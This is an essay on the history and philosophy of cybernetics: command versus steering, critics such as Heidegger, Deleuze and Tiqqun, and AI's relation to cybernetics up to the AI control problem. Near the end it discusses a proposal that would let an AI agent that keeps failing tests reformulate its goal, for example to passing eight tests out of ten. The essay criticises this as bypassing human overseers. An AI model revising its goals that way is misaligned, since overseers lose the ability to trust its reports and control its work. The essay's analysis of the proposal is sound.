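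An observer who treats both men as black boxes will therefore miss part of what makes an exchange a command. But a command also depends on more than how the two sides see their relationship. Bateson mentions a porpoise that gets a fish when it does what its trainer wants, and suggests that if it hates the trainer, pain may only confirm its hatred. The trainer still controls whether the porpoise gets the fish, however the porpoise sees the relationship.

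### Three questions in place of one

A system can steer and obey at once, so it helps more to ask who sets the goal, who or what detects the error, and what changes in response than to ask whether cybernetic control means command or steering.

| System | Who sets the goal? | Who or what detects the error? | What changes in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmsman | The captain, or the helmsman if he sails alone | The helmsman, watching the compass | The angle of the rudder |
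| Thermostat | Whoever can turn the dial | A thermometer in the device | The supply of heat |
| Anti-aircraft gun | Commanders who order the crew to fire on enemy planes | The crew, who see the gap between their sights and the plane | The aim of the gun |
| Homeostat | Ashby, who fixed the limits | A relay in each unit | The unit's own connections |

Those who read control as command mostly point to the goals of cybernetic systems, while those who read it as adaptation mostly point to how the systems respond. So Pickering and his opponents can both describe the homeostat correctly and still disagree about which of its features matters more.

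Ashby gave students a list of regulators that included sunglasses, windscreen wipers, blinking and a predictor for anti-aircraft fire, and asked which variable each one keeps within limits. For the predictor, the answer is presumably the distance between the shell and the plane. Grouping these regulators together is mathematically reasonable, but it means that, like rain on a windscreen, a pilot with his own goal counts as a disturbance.

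Whoever chooses how to detect errors also settles part of the goal. A captain might order his helmsman to steer due west while a current carries the ship south at 2 knots. The helmsman follows the order exactly and sees no error on the compass, but after three hours the ship is 6 nautical miles south of its intended track. Only someone who checks the ship's position can discover this, and the captain may not have given anyone that job.

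The table doesn't show whether the helmsman could have refused. A man sailing his own yacht, a paid sailor and a prisoner with a gun at his back may all move the rudder in the same way. To show that a system involves command, a historian needs to know what would happen to the helmsman if he chose another course, and no diagram of the feedback loop shows that.

### Putting the observer in the picture

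In the early 1970s, second-order cyberneticians tried to restore some of what these diagrams omit. An engineer usually treats a machine as something he can observe and take apart from outside. Heylighen and Joslyn explain that a second-order cybernetician instead regards an organism or a society as an agent that interacts with another agent, the observer. The observer's purposes affect which features of the system he models, and the model may then change the system. For example, if drivers all believe a forecast that a road will be empty, they may choose that road and fill it.

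The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, in *A Ship without a Rudder*, applied this approach to goals. His argument has four steps:

1. To call a system stable, an observer has to compare it with a goal, as when he judges a yacht's course by the buoy it is heading for.
2. The goal must also be stable, or it could not serve as a point of reference. It must therefore have a goal of its own.
3. Either this chain of goals never ends, or it closes in a circle. A goal may be its own goal, or the system and its goal may be goals for each other.
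4. Nothing is a goal until an observer treats it as one, so "it is the observer that determines the goal".

The second step is doubtful, because an anchored buoy stays in place without having a goal. Glanville avoids this objection by defining anything stable enough for people to talk about as having a goal, perhaps a hidden one, and he admits that the need for this goal is "a product of our definition". Richard Taylor's old complaint about purposeful clocks then applies more strongly, since even a stone would have a goal on Glanville's definition.

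His last step is more useful, because it makes anyone who describes a system's purpose responsible for the description. A consultant who reports that a hospital exists to treat as many patients as possible has made a choice, and the nurses may reasonably ask why he did not say that it exists to make people well. But the step also fails to distinguish attributing a goal to a system from setting one. A passenger who decides that a ship is bound for Lisbon has only attributed a goal to it, while the captain's decision determines where it goes. Glanville says that the helmsman, as an observer, has to decide "that the goal is a goal", but a helmsman under orders may simply be accepting what the captain tells him.

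Second-order cybernetics was also less of a break from earlier cybernetics than its name suggests. Glanville himself would like to drop the distinction between first and second order. Heylighen and Joslyn point out that Ashby, McCulloch and Bateson had already accepted that models depend on whoever makes them, and that Pask and other leaders of the later movement had helped develop the earlier one. They also complain that many followers of second-order cybernetics gave up mathematical models for philosophical or literary discussion. This made it harder to check their claims about real systems, including claims about whose goals a particular system serves.

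## Why did philosophers fear cybernetics as total government?

In 1948, the year Wiener published *Cybernetics*, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle imagined a "machine of governance" that might one day make up for the failings of politicians, for better or worse. His remark opens the French polemic *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (2001), by Tiqqun. By then, several philosophers thought cybernetics was turning into such a machine. They worried more about a form of rule that works through information and constant adjustment than about a computer that gives orders. Their objections therefore apply to the adaptive cybernetics that Pickering admires as well as to Wiener's work on gunnery.

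### Heidegger and the steerable world

In 1966, *Der Spiegel* asked the German philosopher Martin Heidegger what came after philosophy, and he answered "cybernetics", as Yuk Hui (2024) recounts in *Cybernetics for the 21st Century*. Heidegger had already made the claim in his lecture "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking", where he called cybernetics "the theory of the steering of the possible planning and arrangement of human labor" (quoted on the web page Ereignis' *Cibernética*).

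Heidegger explained his reasoning more fully in a talk of October 1965, published in English as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (2010). Philosophy once asked what nature, history, law and art are. Separate sciences have taken over these subjects, and they treat their basic concepts as tools to be judged by their results. A doctor, an economist and a linguist can then work together without agreeing on what a person, a price or a word is, as long as each can describe the subject as a process steered by information. Cybernetics supplies that description, so it unites the sciences as philosophy used to.

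People fit badly into this scheme because they may not act as planned. Heidegger said that cybernetics regarded them for the time being as "a disturbing factor", and that it would come to treat freedom itself as something planned and steerable. He named no cybernetician here, but his description is close to Ashby's theory, which treats a person's decision as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. Beer even thought that people could calculate the right amount of freedom, though he wanted to protect it. Heidegger had allowed for such good intentions when he said that planned freedom would seem to be industrial society's only chance of a humane life.

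Heidegger said that human beings look like the masters of technology but serve a power that makes everything, including themselves, available to order. This power is the enframing that Pickering borrowed, and Heidegger did not blame engineers or governments for it. The idea could explain how steering spreads without anybody planning it, but it ignores differences that matter a great deal to people who live under a government. A Chilean factory worker had good reason to care whether Allende or a junta received his factory's figures, and Heidegger's account does not explain why.

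Heidegger's account is also hard to test. He conceded that his remarks might look like "a series of unproved assertions", and asked whether the demand for proof belongs in this kind of thinking. He did make one prediction, that cybernetics was certain to dominate. Hui observes that philosophy departments have survived while cybernetics has almost vanished from universities, but suggests that it may have become like air, present but unnoticed. If the field's success and its disappearance would both confirm the prediction, neither is good evidence for it.

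### Dupuy and the missing commander

In *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that Heidegger misunderstood what cybernetics did to human beings. In Dupuy's reading, Heidegger saw it as the height of Descartes' project, in which a conscious subject with a will of its own masters nature. Dupuy, who worked from the proceedings of the Macy conferences, found the cyberneticians rejecting the idea of such a subject. If a simple feedback mechanism can imitate the will, a person needs no inner commander. When the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie defended Freud's unconscious at the conferences, his colleagues mocked him because they thought he was hiding a second subject behind the first. A few years later, Jacques Lacan similarly replaced Freud's death wish with a machine that merely repeats itself.

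Dupuy concludes that cybernetics raised the human subject as well as lowering it. A scientist who models the mind as a mechanism turns it into something people can rebuild, and so claims more power over it than any earlier psychologist did. Dupuy asks in whose name people will use this power if their own will is only another mechanism.

His correction fits the 1965 talk poorly, because Heidegger said there that the human being was the servant of technology and that people and things had both become stock to be ordered up. Giving up the idea of a self in command also does little to protect people from being commanded by others, since Ashby proposed Blitz therapy without needing a theory of a sovereign self.

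Dupuy also offers a better test of Heidegger's claim that scientists now care only about results. Molecular biologists borrowed from cybernetics the idea that the genome works like a computer program. According to Dupuy, theories of biological self-organisation later provided decisive arguments against this idea, so some scientists were still asking what a genome is. But he adds that the idea had considerable technological consequences even though it was false, which is roughly what Heidegger would have expected.

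### Deleuze's moulds and modulation

Gilles Deleuze's short essay *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990) is about institutions that adapt to people. Deleuze started from Michel Foucault's history of "disciplinary" societies, in which people pass from one enclosed place to another, from family to school, barracks and factory, and perhaps to hospital or prison. Each place is like a mould that gives everyone the same shape. Deleuze thought that since the Second World War these institutions had been giving way to "control", which he called modulation and compared to a mould that keeps changing its own shape.

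| Area of life | Discipline | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A factory that keeps wages level | A company that varies each salary by merit |
| Education | School and examinations | Perpetual training and continuous assessment |
| Punishment | Prison | An electronic tag that keeps an offender at home at certain hours |
| Medicine | Hospital | Searching for people at risk of illness |
| Identification | A signature and a number | A password |

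Deleuze's colleague Félix Guattari imagined a city where people use an electronic card to raise barriers when they leave their homes and neighbourhoods. The card might not work on a particular day or between certain hours. For Deleuze, the barrier matters less than the computer that tracks where everybody is. He also wrote that individuals were becoming "dividuals", people whom institutions handle as separate pieces of data. A bank, for example, may deal with a customer's credit score without dealing with the customer.

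Deleuze observed that neighbourhood clinics and day care at first freed patients from the hospital, but could also become part of a system of control as harsh as confinement. He declined to say whether societies of confinement or societies of control were worse, since he saw liberation and enslavement in both. His warning applies to Kingsley Hall, Pickering's favourite example, because patients who leave an asylum may still be under other people's power.

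Deleuze's essay never mentions cybernetics, and he took the word "control" from the novelist William Burroughs. The connection to cybernetics is clearer in *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), which he wrote with Guattari. In a passage that Tiqqun quotes, they describe a "new kind of enslavement" in which people and machines communicate with each other, whereas people used to operate machines from outside. This is awkward for Pickering, who admires machines such as Musicolour because the person and the machine respond to each other.

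### Tiqqun and resistance as information

*Reading The Cybernetic Hypothesis* (Winn, 2010) discusses an essay on cybernetics from the French journal Tiqqun. The essay argues that cybernetics has replaced liberalism as the theory behind modern government. Liberals hoped that individuals pursuing their own interests would produce the common good. In the cybernetic view, the survival needs of a larger system "pilot" each individual's behaviour. Governing then means coordinating information, as the political scientist Karl Deutsch proposed. In Tiqqun's summary, he wanted rulers to lose none of the information coming from their subjects, find correlations in it, and stay close to every community.

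For Tiqqun, self-regulation is therefore a method of rule. The essay quotes a maxim that a system regains its balance fastest when it detects and corrects problems where they arise. Beer's kettle plant did this when it found a new supplier without involving head office. Tiqqun finds the same logic in community policing, which absorbs trouble locally before it can spread. The essay also lists the principles that the systems writer Joël de Rosnay proposed for a balanced society in 1975, including preserving variety, decentralising, preferring objectives to detailed programmes, and "To evolve: let yourself be attacked." Pickering could accept most of this list as advice on living with an unpredictable world, but Tiqqun reads it as advice to rulers.

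Protest can then strengthen the government it opposes. In Tiqqun's account, the French campaign against genetically modified crops and the scare over mad cow disease both ended in tighter tracking of people and things. The essay never sets out its argument in order, but it comes to this:

1. A ruler who only gives orders learns little from disobedience, except whom to punish.
2. An adaptive ruler treats disobedience as an error signal, and changes his methods until it stops.
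3. His goals stay the same.
4. Each act of resistance therefore makes his methods better suited to his goals.
5. So he governs more completely than a ruler who only gives orders.

This argument threatens the adaptive reading more than the history of anti-aircraft guns does, because someone can accept Pickering's description of what cybernetic machines do and still make it. *Cybernetics in Action* suggests that the Situationists, a group of radical artists and writers who attacked cybernetics in the 1960s, may have misunderstood what cyberneticians meant by control. That reply does not work against Tiqqun, whose complaint is about adaptation. The homeostat even fits the argument's second and third steps, since it adapted to limits that only Ashby could move.

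A hypothetical delivery company pays couriers £5 a trip and wants 95 per cent of its meals to arrive within half an hour. One Friday the couriers all log off to demand a say in the target. A manager who relies on orders might sack the leaders and lose many of the others. An adaptive program might instead identify the couriers most likely to log off, offer them £6 on Fridays, and go back to £5 once they stop acting together. The company would meet its target and learn how much extra pay it takes to prevent a protest. The couriers would briefly earn more but have no more say in the target than before.

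The fourth step assumes that only the ruler learns. The couriers might log off on Saturday, or agree to refuse the extra pound. By Ashby's law, the company would then need more responses. Tiqqun itself quotes Deleuze as saying that control societies "have leaks everywhere". The company could also reduce the couriers' options, as Guattari's card does. A barrier with only two responses, open and shut, can stop people who might have had a hundred different plans for the other side. So an adaptive ruler may govern very effectively, but partly by preventing actions he could not have adapted to.

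The third step can also be false. Suppose the protest wins the couriers a majority on the company's board, and they abolish the half-hour target. The company has adapted again, but it would be odd to call this more complete domination. Tiqqun comes close to doing so, because the essay treats direct democracy as a way for the system to collect all the information in its parts. On that view, the couriers are under cybernetic control whether they lose, get £6 or run the company, so the theory can't explain why they might prefer one outcome to another.

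Pickering could answer that he values mutual adaptation, which was the aim at Kingsley Hall. This answer works only if both sides can change the goal. The company in the example and its couriers also adapt to each other, so "dance of agency" describes them as well as it describes Pask and his musicians. To distinguish the two cases, Pickering has to ask who sets the goal, which he cannot learn from his ontology.

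### Simondon and Hui

Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, was interested in cybernetics but critical of it. Hui notes that Simondon compared Wiener's *Cybernetics* to Descartes' *Discourse on Method* and regarded it as a new theory of knowledge. But Simondon thought living beings differ essentially from machines. He therefore argued that people have a job no machine can do, which is to understand machines and take responsibility for how machines relate to each other. He also thought common ownership of factories would not by itself end workers' alienation, because the workers might still not understand the equipment.

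Tiqqun replies that teaching everybody about technology would not change existing power relations. This is true of a courier who can explain the pay program but cannot change it. In the passage Tiqqun quotes, however, Simondon says that common ownership reduces alienation only if it leads people to understand their machines, so he expected workers to need both ownership and understanding.

Hui accepts much of Tiqqun's description but not its conclusion. He points out that second-order cyberneticians began to speak of recursion instead of feedback. A recursive process works on its own results, as when cyberneticians study cybernetics. Such a system can use contingency, or unplanned events, to change how it works. Hui therefore says that cybernetics introduced a new kind of technocracy, which "welcomes contingency and irregularities," whereas older kinds managed everything from the top.

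He agrees that political uses of cybernetics tend to produce police states, but thinks the same flexibility could serve socialist, communist or free-market management. He also thinks cyberneticians are naive to insist that their science is objective, and wants a philosophy of cybernetics that goes beyond Heidegger's verdict and the critique of surveillance. His own proposal is less definite. He compares modern people to Bateson's alcoholic, caught in a positive feedback loop of progress, and asks for technologies that belong to particular places, though such technologies can still serve whoever rules there.

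### How well the critique fits the evidence

Tiqqun's history of cybernetics is not very reliable. It draws on Wiener, von Neumann, Bateson, Deutsch and a group of French systems writers, rather than the British cyberneticians who matter most to Pickering. Winn notes that the essay quotes many sources without precise references, which makes it hard to check. The essay also dates Deutsch's book *The Nerves of Government* to 1953 instead of 1963, and the General Problem Solver, an early AI program from the late 1950s, to 1972.

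A more serious problem is that almost nothing could count against the essay's main claim. If a government tolerates a protest, Tiqqun can say the system has absorbed it, and if the police break it up, Tiqqun can say the system has removed a disturbance. The essay recommends sabotage, withdrawal and panic, so a successful revolt might count as evidence that cybernetic rule has limits, but a failed one would be more proof of its power.

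Deleuze's claims are easier to check, and several describe real practices. Employers vary pay by measured performance, courts order electronic tags, and many offices have doors that open only for certain cards at certain times. But he was too quick to announce the end of the old institutions. He wrote in 1990 that everyone knew prisons, schools and hospitals were finished, "whatever the length of their expiration periods". All three still exist more than thirty years later, but his prediction can't be proved wrong because that qualification leaves it without a deadline.

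Tiqqun is more convincing about prison, which it treats as the last resort after a series of milder controls. An electronic tag works largely because the wearer can go to prison for removing it. This kind of modulation depends on command, so it has not replaced command. Hui also mentions China's one-child policy, which he describes as implicitly an application of cybernetics. But the policy was an order limiting how many children a couple could have, and officials did not need to disguise it as self-regulation.

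In *Heidegger on Technology’s Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, the philosopher Iain Thomson (2025) asks, as Heidegger did, how technology is transforming people and what, if anything, they should do about it. He considers recent information technology alongside nuclear technology, genome engineering and synthetic biology. Tiqqun's argument applies more directly to AI services that change in response to their users. When a company retrains a chatbot after complaints, it may be giving people what they asked for or learning how to keep them subscribed. The retraining could look the same in both cases, so a critic would have to find out whether complaints can also change the company's goals.

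## Did artificial intelligence turn away from cybernetics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name partly because one of the field's founders wanted to avoid Wiener, though a company that retrains its chatbot after complaints is using feedback in Wiener's sense. In a common version of the story, AI turned away from cybernetics in 1956 and has only recently come back. The Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI*, a report of a lecture by Colin Williams, gives a brief version. In its account, cyberneticians wanted machines that learn and adapt like organisms, but the mathematician John McCarthy and others at a meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire chose machines that follow logical rules. Their approach dominated universities for decades, and today's machine learning is a partial return to the cybernetic approach.

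### The proposal and the name

McCarthy planned the meeting with Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, Claude Shannon, and Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), they asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten men could work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Beer, by contrast, thought that nobody could ever fully describe a brain.

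Even so, much of the proposal is cybernetic. One of its seven topics was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts, and it lists McCulloch and Albert Uttley of the Ratio Club among those who had worked on this. Shannon wanted to design brain models for a series of environments, starting with simple ones that were indifferent rather than hostile. Minsky described a machine that people could train by trial and error, given some criterion of success. He hoped it would build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in that model before taking them.

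Rochester took a similar idea from Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation*. In Rochester's version, the brain builds little engines that imitate the outside world. A person with a familiar problem forms a goal, thinks of an action, runs the engine to predict the result, and acts if the prediction matches the goal. If every reasonable action fails, the engine must be wrong, and the person has to modify it until it works. Rochester thought this might take a little randomness or, for problems that had long resisted solution, a bizarre departure from the usual methods. But he did not want the randomness to be blind, because he expected chaos if a computer carried out a random instruction once in every 10,000 steps.

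McCarthy was the least cybernetic of the four. He doubted that a machine would develop complicated behaviour by applying trial and error directly to its senses and movements. He wanted the machine to use trial and error at a higher level, by stating conjectures in a language and testing them.

More than thirty years later, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that one reason for inventing the term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought the cyberneticians' concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. This is good evidence of McCarthy's own motives, but he gave it as only one reason and did not speak for the other organisers. He also reported that Minsky denied any influence from Wiener but acknowledged that of McCulloch and Walter Pitts,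 the logician who had worked with McCulloch on nerve-net theory. McCarthy advised historians who want to know what the organisers had in mind to read the proposal, which does not look like a declaration of a break with cybernetics.

McCarthy considered programming a more important difference. He recalled that Dartmouth was where people first publicly emphasised programming computers, rather than building special machines, as the key to AI. He said that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms, though he conceded that Turing had made the point in 1950. McCarthy was not quite right about Ashby, who had accepted in 1946 that he could model his ideas on Turing's computer. But Ashby built the homeostat anyway, and most cyberneticians also preferred to build machines. The two fields therefore differed in method, though not necessarily in theory, because a program can imitate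 a feedback loop as well as a logical argument.

### Who came to Dartmouth and Teddington

*Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the meeting from the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. The meeting lasted about eight weeks, and between three and eight people came on a typical day. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty attendees, including Ashby, McCulloch and Julian Bigelow, who had built the anti-aircraft predictor with Wiener. MacKay had planned to stay for the whole summer but did not come, and Wiener is not on the list.

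Ashby spoke on 23 July and described the homeostat. The notes record two of its weaknesses that he had already discussed in print, forgetfulness and long search times. According to Solomonoff's notes, McCarthy thought the only real problem in AI was speeding up such searches, and Ashby "feels the same but has fewer ideas". But Ashby wanted to start slowly, like evolution, and work up to complex behaviour, while McCarthy and his friends looked for shortcuts, usually called heuristics.

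More's attendance record, which covers only part of the summer, lists Ashby on two days. His visit shows that the organisers wanted to hear from him, but not that he changed their minds. The notes on other speakers are stronger evidence against a split between logic and learning. Arthur Samuel had written a program that played checkers, and Solomonoff observed that Samuel was interested entirely in learning and not so much in the game. Alex Bernstein suggested improving a chess program by adjusting it until it chose the moves that the winner of a past game had played. This is correction by feedback, although the feedback would have come from a finished game.

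The two groups met again in November 1958 at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, near London, for a symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes". McCarthy and Minsky gave papers, as did Ashby, McCulloch, MacKay and Pask. They were working on different things but still thought their work worth presenting to each other. McCarthy proposed a program that would reason from stated facts, such as where he and his car were, to a plan for getting from his desk to the airport. Pask described devices in which metal threads grew through a chemical solution.

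Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, uses unpublished archives to examine the "complex relationships" between these fields in the 1950s, a description that does not fit a clean break in 1956. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, argue however that McCarthy and Minsky coined the name "artificial intelligence" to oppose connectionism, the attempt to get intelligent behaviour from many simple connected units. This is hard to reconcile with the Dartmouth proposal, which included neuron nets among its topics. Their own evidence suggests a later split, since they note that large conferences still brought both schools together in the early 1960s.

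### Two ways across a room

The difference between the two styles is easiest to see in robots. Suppose a robot has to reach a door on the far side of a room, and a box stands in the way. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, would have gone about it roughly like this:

1. The robot's camera took a picture, and a program worked out where the walls, the box and the door were.
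2. The program stored this as a set of statements, for example that the box was in a certain place.
3. A planning program searched for a series of actions leading from the present situation to the goal, and checked that each action would be possible when its turn came.
4. The robot carried out the plan, and made another if something went wrong.

One of Grey Walter's tortoises could have found the door without any of this if there had been a light beside it. Rodney Brooks of MIT, who had built his own version of a tortoise as a boy, revived this approach in the mid-1980s. He built a robot's behaviour in layers. One layer steered it away from anything close, another made it wander, and a third picked a distant place and headed for it. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but none needed a complete description of the room. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because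 a robot can always look at it again.

If somebody moves the box while Shakey is on its way, one of its stored statements about the room becomes false, and Shakey may not detect the change until it hits something. Brooks's robot steers round the box. But if the door is locked and the key is in the next room, a planner with the right facts can plan to fetch the key first, while a robot that only avoids obstacles and heads for places cannot.

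The robots differed less than their reputations suggest. Shakey used feedback, since it had bump sensors and could replan after a failure. Cardon and colleagues name Charles Rosen, who led the project, among the people connectionism inspired. Brooks designed his robots' layers by hand, and the layers did not learn. In 2002 iRobot, which he co-founded, launched the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that at first navigated largely by bumping into things and turning. Later models map the house so they can clean it in rows.

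Planning was also easier for Shakey than it would have been in an ordinary house. Cardon and colleagues describe its surroundings, a few rooms and objects, as a "toy" world whose contents fitted the program's rules. Early symbolic AI, which represented the world in statements and reasoned from them, worked well in such places but badly elsewhere. Funding for it began to run out in the early 1970s.

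### How neural networks fell and rose

The Perceptron was a direct descendant of cybernetics. Frank Rosenblatt developed this image-recognition machine at Cornell University between 1957 and 1961 with money from the US Navy. Its 400 photocells were connected to artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplied its inputs by weights, added them up and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Electric motors turned potentiometers to change the weights as the machine learned. Rosenblatt let the machine organise itself from examples, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had worked out their networks by logic.

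In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what Perceptrons could not do. The best-known example, which Cardon and colleagues repeat, is a neuron that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The neuron must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be at least zero. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

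Three neurons can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the third fires if the first is active and the second is not. The difficulty was training them, because when the third neuron gives the wrong answer, it isn't clear which of the others caused the error. Ashby had run into the same problem with DAMS, his network of a hundred valves, and concluded that a correction has to reach roughly the parts that caused the failure. The switches in his homeostat received only a signal that something had gone wrong. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, directs the correction by calculating how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the final error, then adjusting every weight in the direction that lowers it.

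Neural networks also received less funding than symbolic AI. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the AI research funding from the US Air Force and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, according to figures Cardon and colleagues take from another historian. Almost all of the group worked on symbolic AI. McCarthy credits the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider for this funding. Licklider had argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the relevant science. Military funding is therefore as good a reason to distrust symbolic AI as it is to distrust cybernetics.

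It seems doubtful that AI would have reached its present state much sooner without this setback, though the networks' defenders sometimes imply it. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using fast graphics processors, won a contest to classify photographs by a wide margin. A researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalls that it cut the error rate by about ten percentage points, and that Yann LeCun told the audience such models were exactly the same as the ones he had invented in the 1980s. If so, better funding in 1970 might have produced backpropagation earlier, but it could not have supplied the pictures or the processors.

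Cardon and colleagues also count citations. By their measure, connectionism led in the early cybernetic period, symbolic AI from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionism again from the mid-1990s. They found the publications by searching for terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" for connectionism and "expert system" and "Lisp" for symbolic AI. Neither list includes cybernetics, feedback or adaptive control, so the count tracks neural networks rather than cybernetics as a whole. Engineers kept using feedback in aircraft and factories throughout these periods. The map of frequently cited authors places Brooks on the symbolic side, among the critics of symbolic AI, because the same papers cite both him and symbolic researchers.

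### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and learns from rewards which actions are worth taking. Suppose a robot estimates that it is 10 steps from the door. It takes one step and now estimates that it is 6 steps away. This suggests that the first spot was 7 steps from the door (1 + 6), so the robot corrects its estimate for that spot part of the way, perhaps to 8.5. After many crossings the estimates become accurate, and the robot can choose the step that brings it closest to the door. Like a cybernetic tortoise, the robot senses and responds, but it also remembers what it learned on earlier crossings.

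Reinforcement learning fits the definition of feedback, and *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a special case of cybernetics. It also belongs to AI's own beginnings. Samuel's checkers program learned in much the same way, by using later positions to correct its estimate of an earlier one, and Minsky's proposal for Dartmouth described a machine trained by success and failure. This shared history is another reason to doubt that the field chose one of two separate approaches.

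### Do today's networks vindicate cybernetics?

In a 2018 passage reproduced on the web page *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the computer scientist Michael Jordan argues that Wiener's agenda has come to dominate "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". He associates Wiener with statistics, pattern recognition, information theory and control theory, and McCarthy with an emphasis on logic. He expects this dominance to be temporary.

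Training a neural network resembles cybernetic adaptation in some ways. A network learns to recognise cats by correcting its errors, without anyone writing rules for what a cat looks like. The network classifies an image, a program measures the error, and the error is used to adjust the weights. The designers choose what counts as success but cannot say beforehand which weights will achieve it, just as Ashby set the homeostat's limits without knowing which connections would satisfy them. They often cannot explain the trained network either, so they have to study it partly as a black box.

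But a network that learns from stored pictures does not act on anything. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the error does not change the next picture. When a homeostat moved a magnet or a tortoise turned a corner, it changed what it would sense next, and Pickering admires this exchange. A language model also begins by predicting the next word in texts that people have already written, and its predictions do not change those texts.

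The closest cybernetic ancestor of this kind of training is Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor. Wiener fitted his weights to one recorded flight and tested them on another, much as engineers today fit a network to one set of data and test it on a separate set. The success of trained networks therefore vindicates Wiener's statistical work on gunnery, which is central to the command reading, more than it vindicates the work of those who built homeostats and tortoises.

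Later stages of training come closer to the British machines. A language model produces answers, people or programs grade them, and the grades change its weights. When it works as an agent, it may run a program, read the error message and try again, so its actions affect what it sees next. But it also writes plans and tests conjectures in words, which is roughly the trial and error through language that McCarthy called for in 1955. A modern agent's way of learning comes mostly from cybernetics, though much of how it works comes from the symbolic tradition.

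Cardon and colleagues describe the change in terms of goals. In their account, the designers of symbolic machines put both the world and the target inside the program, while the designers of neural networks empty the program so that "the world can adopt its own target". This is misleading, because the world does not determine whether a photograph counts as a picture of a dog or of a sofa with a dog on it. In the 2012 contest, people had sorted the photographs into a thousand categories, and the network had to reproduce their choices.

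### The missing science of agents

Wang and colleagues think cybernetics can still do more for AI. They observe that engineers have built long-running agents by trial and error and have no theory of when an agent will stay on its task. They derive six principles from classical cybernetics and apply them to writing code, operating computers and doing research. The table lists some of the failures they describe and the remedies they propose.

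| Cybernetic idea | How an agent fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | It sees a failed test and repeats its old plan | Reject further edits until it has diagnosed the failure |
| Requisite variety | It has only text-editing tools for a job that needs others | Add tools and arrange them in levels |
| Homeostasis | It drifts away from the original task | Restate the task every 20 to 50 steps |
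| Black box | It trusts outdated information about a computer | Make it probe with harmless commands first |
| Second-order cybernetics | It goes in circles without noticing | Monitor its recent actions for repetition |
| Limited channels | Old messages crowd out useful information | Summarise them and discard the rest |

Most of this is sensible. They would also sort an agent's commands into read-only, reversible and destructive ones, and require human approval for the destructive ones however confident the agent is.

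The derivations are shakier. For requisite variety, Wang and colleagues require an agent to have at least as much variety as its environment. An ordinary computer can be in far more states than any agent could distinguish, so no agent could meet this requirement. In Ashby's example, a general needed only one bit if all that mattered was which of two bridges the enemy would cross. Somebody has to decide which differences matter before the law can be applied, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how to decide.

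Wang and colleagues also change Ashby's theory of ultrastability. In the homeostat, repeated failure changed the connections but not the limits Ashby had set. In their version, repeated failure can change the limits themselves, which for an agent means its goal. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass ten tests and keeps failing two of them. Ashby's design would have the agent keep trying new methods, but theirs might let it "reformulate" the task as passing eight tests. They see the danger, and suggest asking a human overseer or requiring explicit confirmation in some cases. But asking a person is only one of the options they list for revising a goal, so the agent may make a decision that Ashby had kept for himself.

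They answer the objection that none of this is new by saying that cybernetics explains why existing practices work. They also call their recommendations specific and falsifiable, but they report no experiment. Researchers could easily design one that gives the same agent the same few hundred programming tasks with and without the rule about diagnosing failures, and counts how many it completes. They could drop the rule if it made no difference. An improvement would support the rule but provide little evidence for cybernetics, since programmers were telling each other to read the error message long before anyone derived the advice from Wiener.

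A better test would use a prediction that depends more on the theory. Wang and colleagues call monitoring an agent's own recent actions the "highest-value, lowest-cost intervention" in all three of their fields, ahead of better memory or more tools. Researchers could add each remedy separately to the same agent and compare the improvement with the cost. If summarising old messages helped more for less money, the ranking would be wrong. Even then, Wang and colleagues could keep the six principles and reorder them, because neither Ashby nor Wiener ranks them.

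## Where did the AI control problem get its idea of control?

The AI control problem is the question of how people can keep highly capable AI systems from acting against human purposes. Ashby and Wiener had both written about parts of it by 1960, but other people who think about clever machines may well arrive at the same worry independently. To show that later work drew on theirs, a historian needs evidence such as a quotation or a citation, not just a resemblance.

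### Ashby's chess-player

In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby asked whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. One traditional argument for the existence of God treats it as obvious that it cannot. According to an editor's introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he answered that it eventually can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The additional design comes from the environment, so the machine's true designer is the person and the environment together.

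A poor chess player might build a machine that varies its moves and keeps the ones that win. He has to tell it what counts as winning, but he doesn't have to know how to win. After enough games against good opponents, the machine may beat him, though it is still pursuing the goal he chose.

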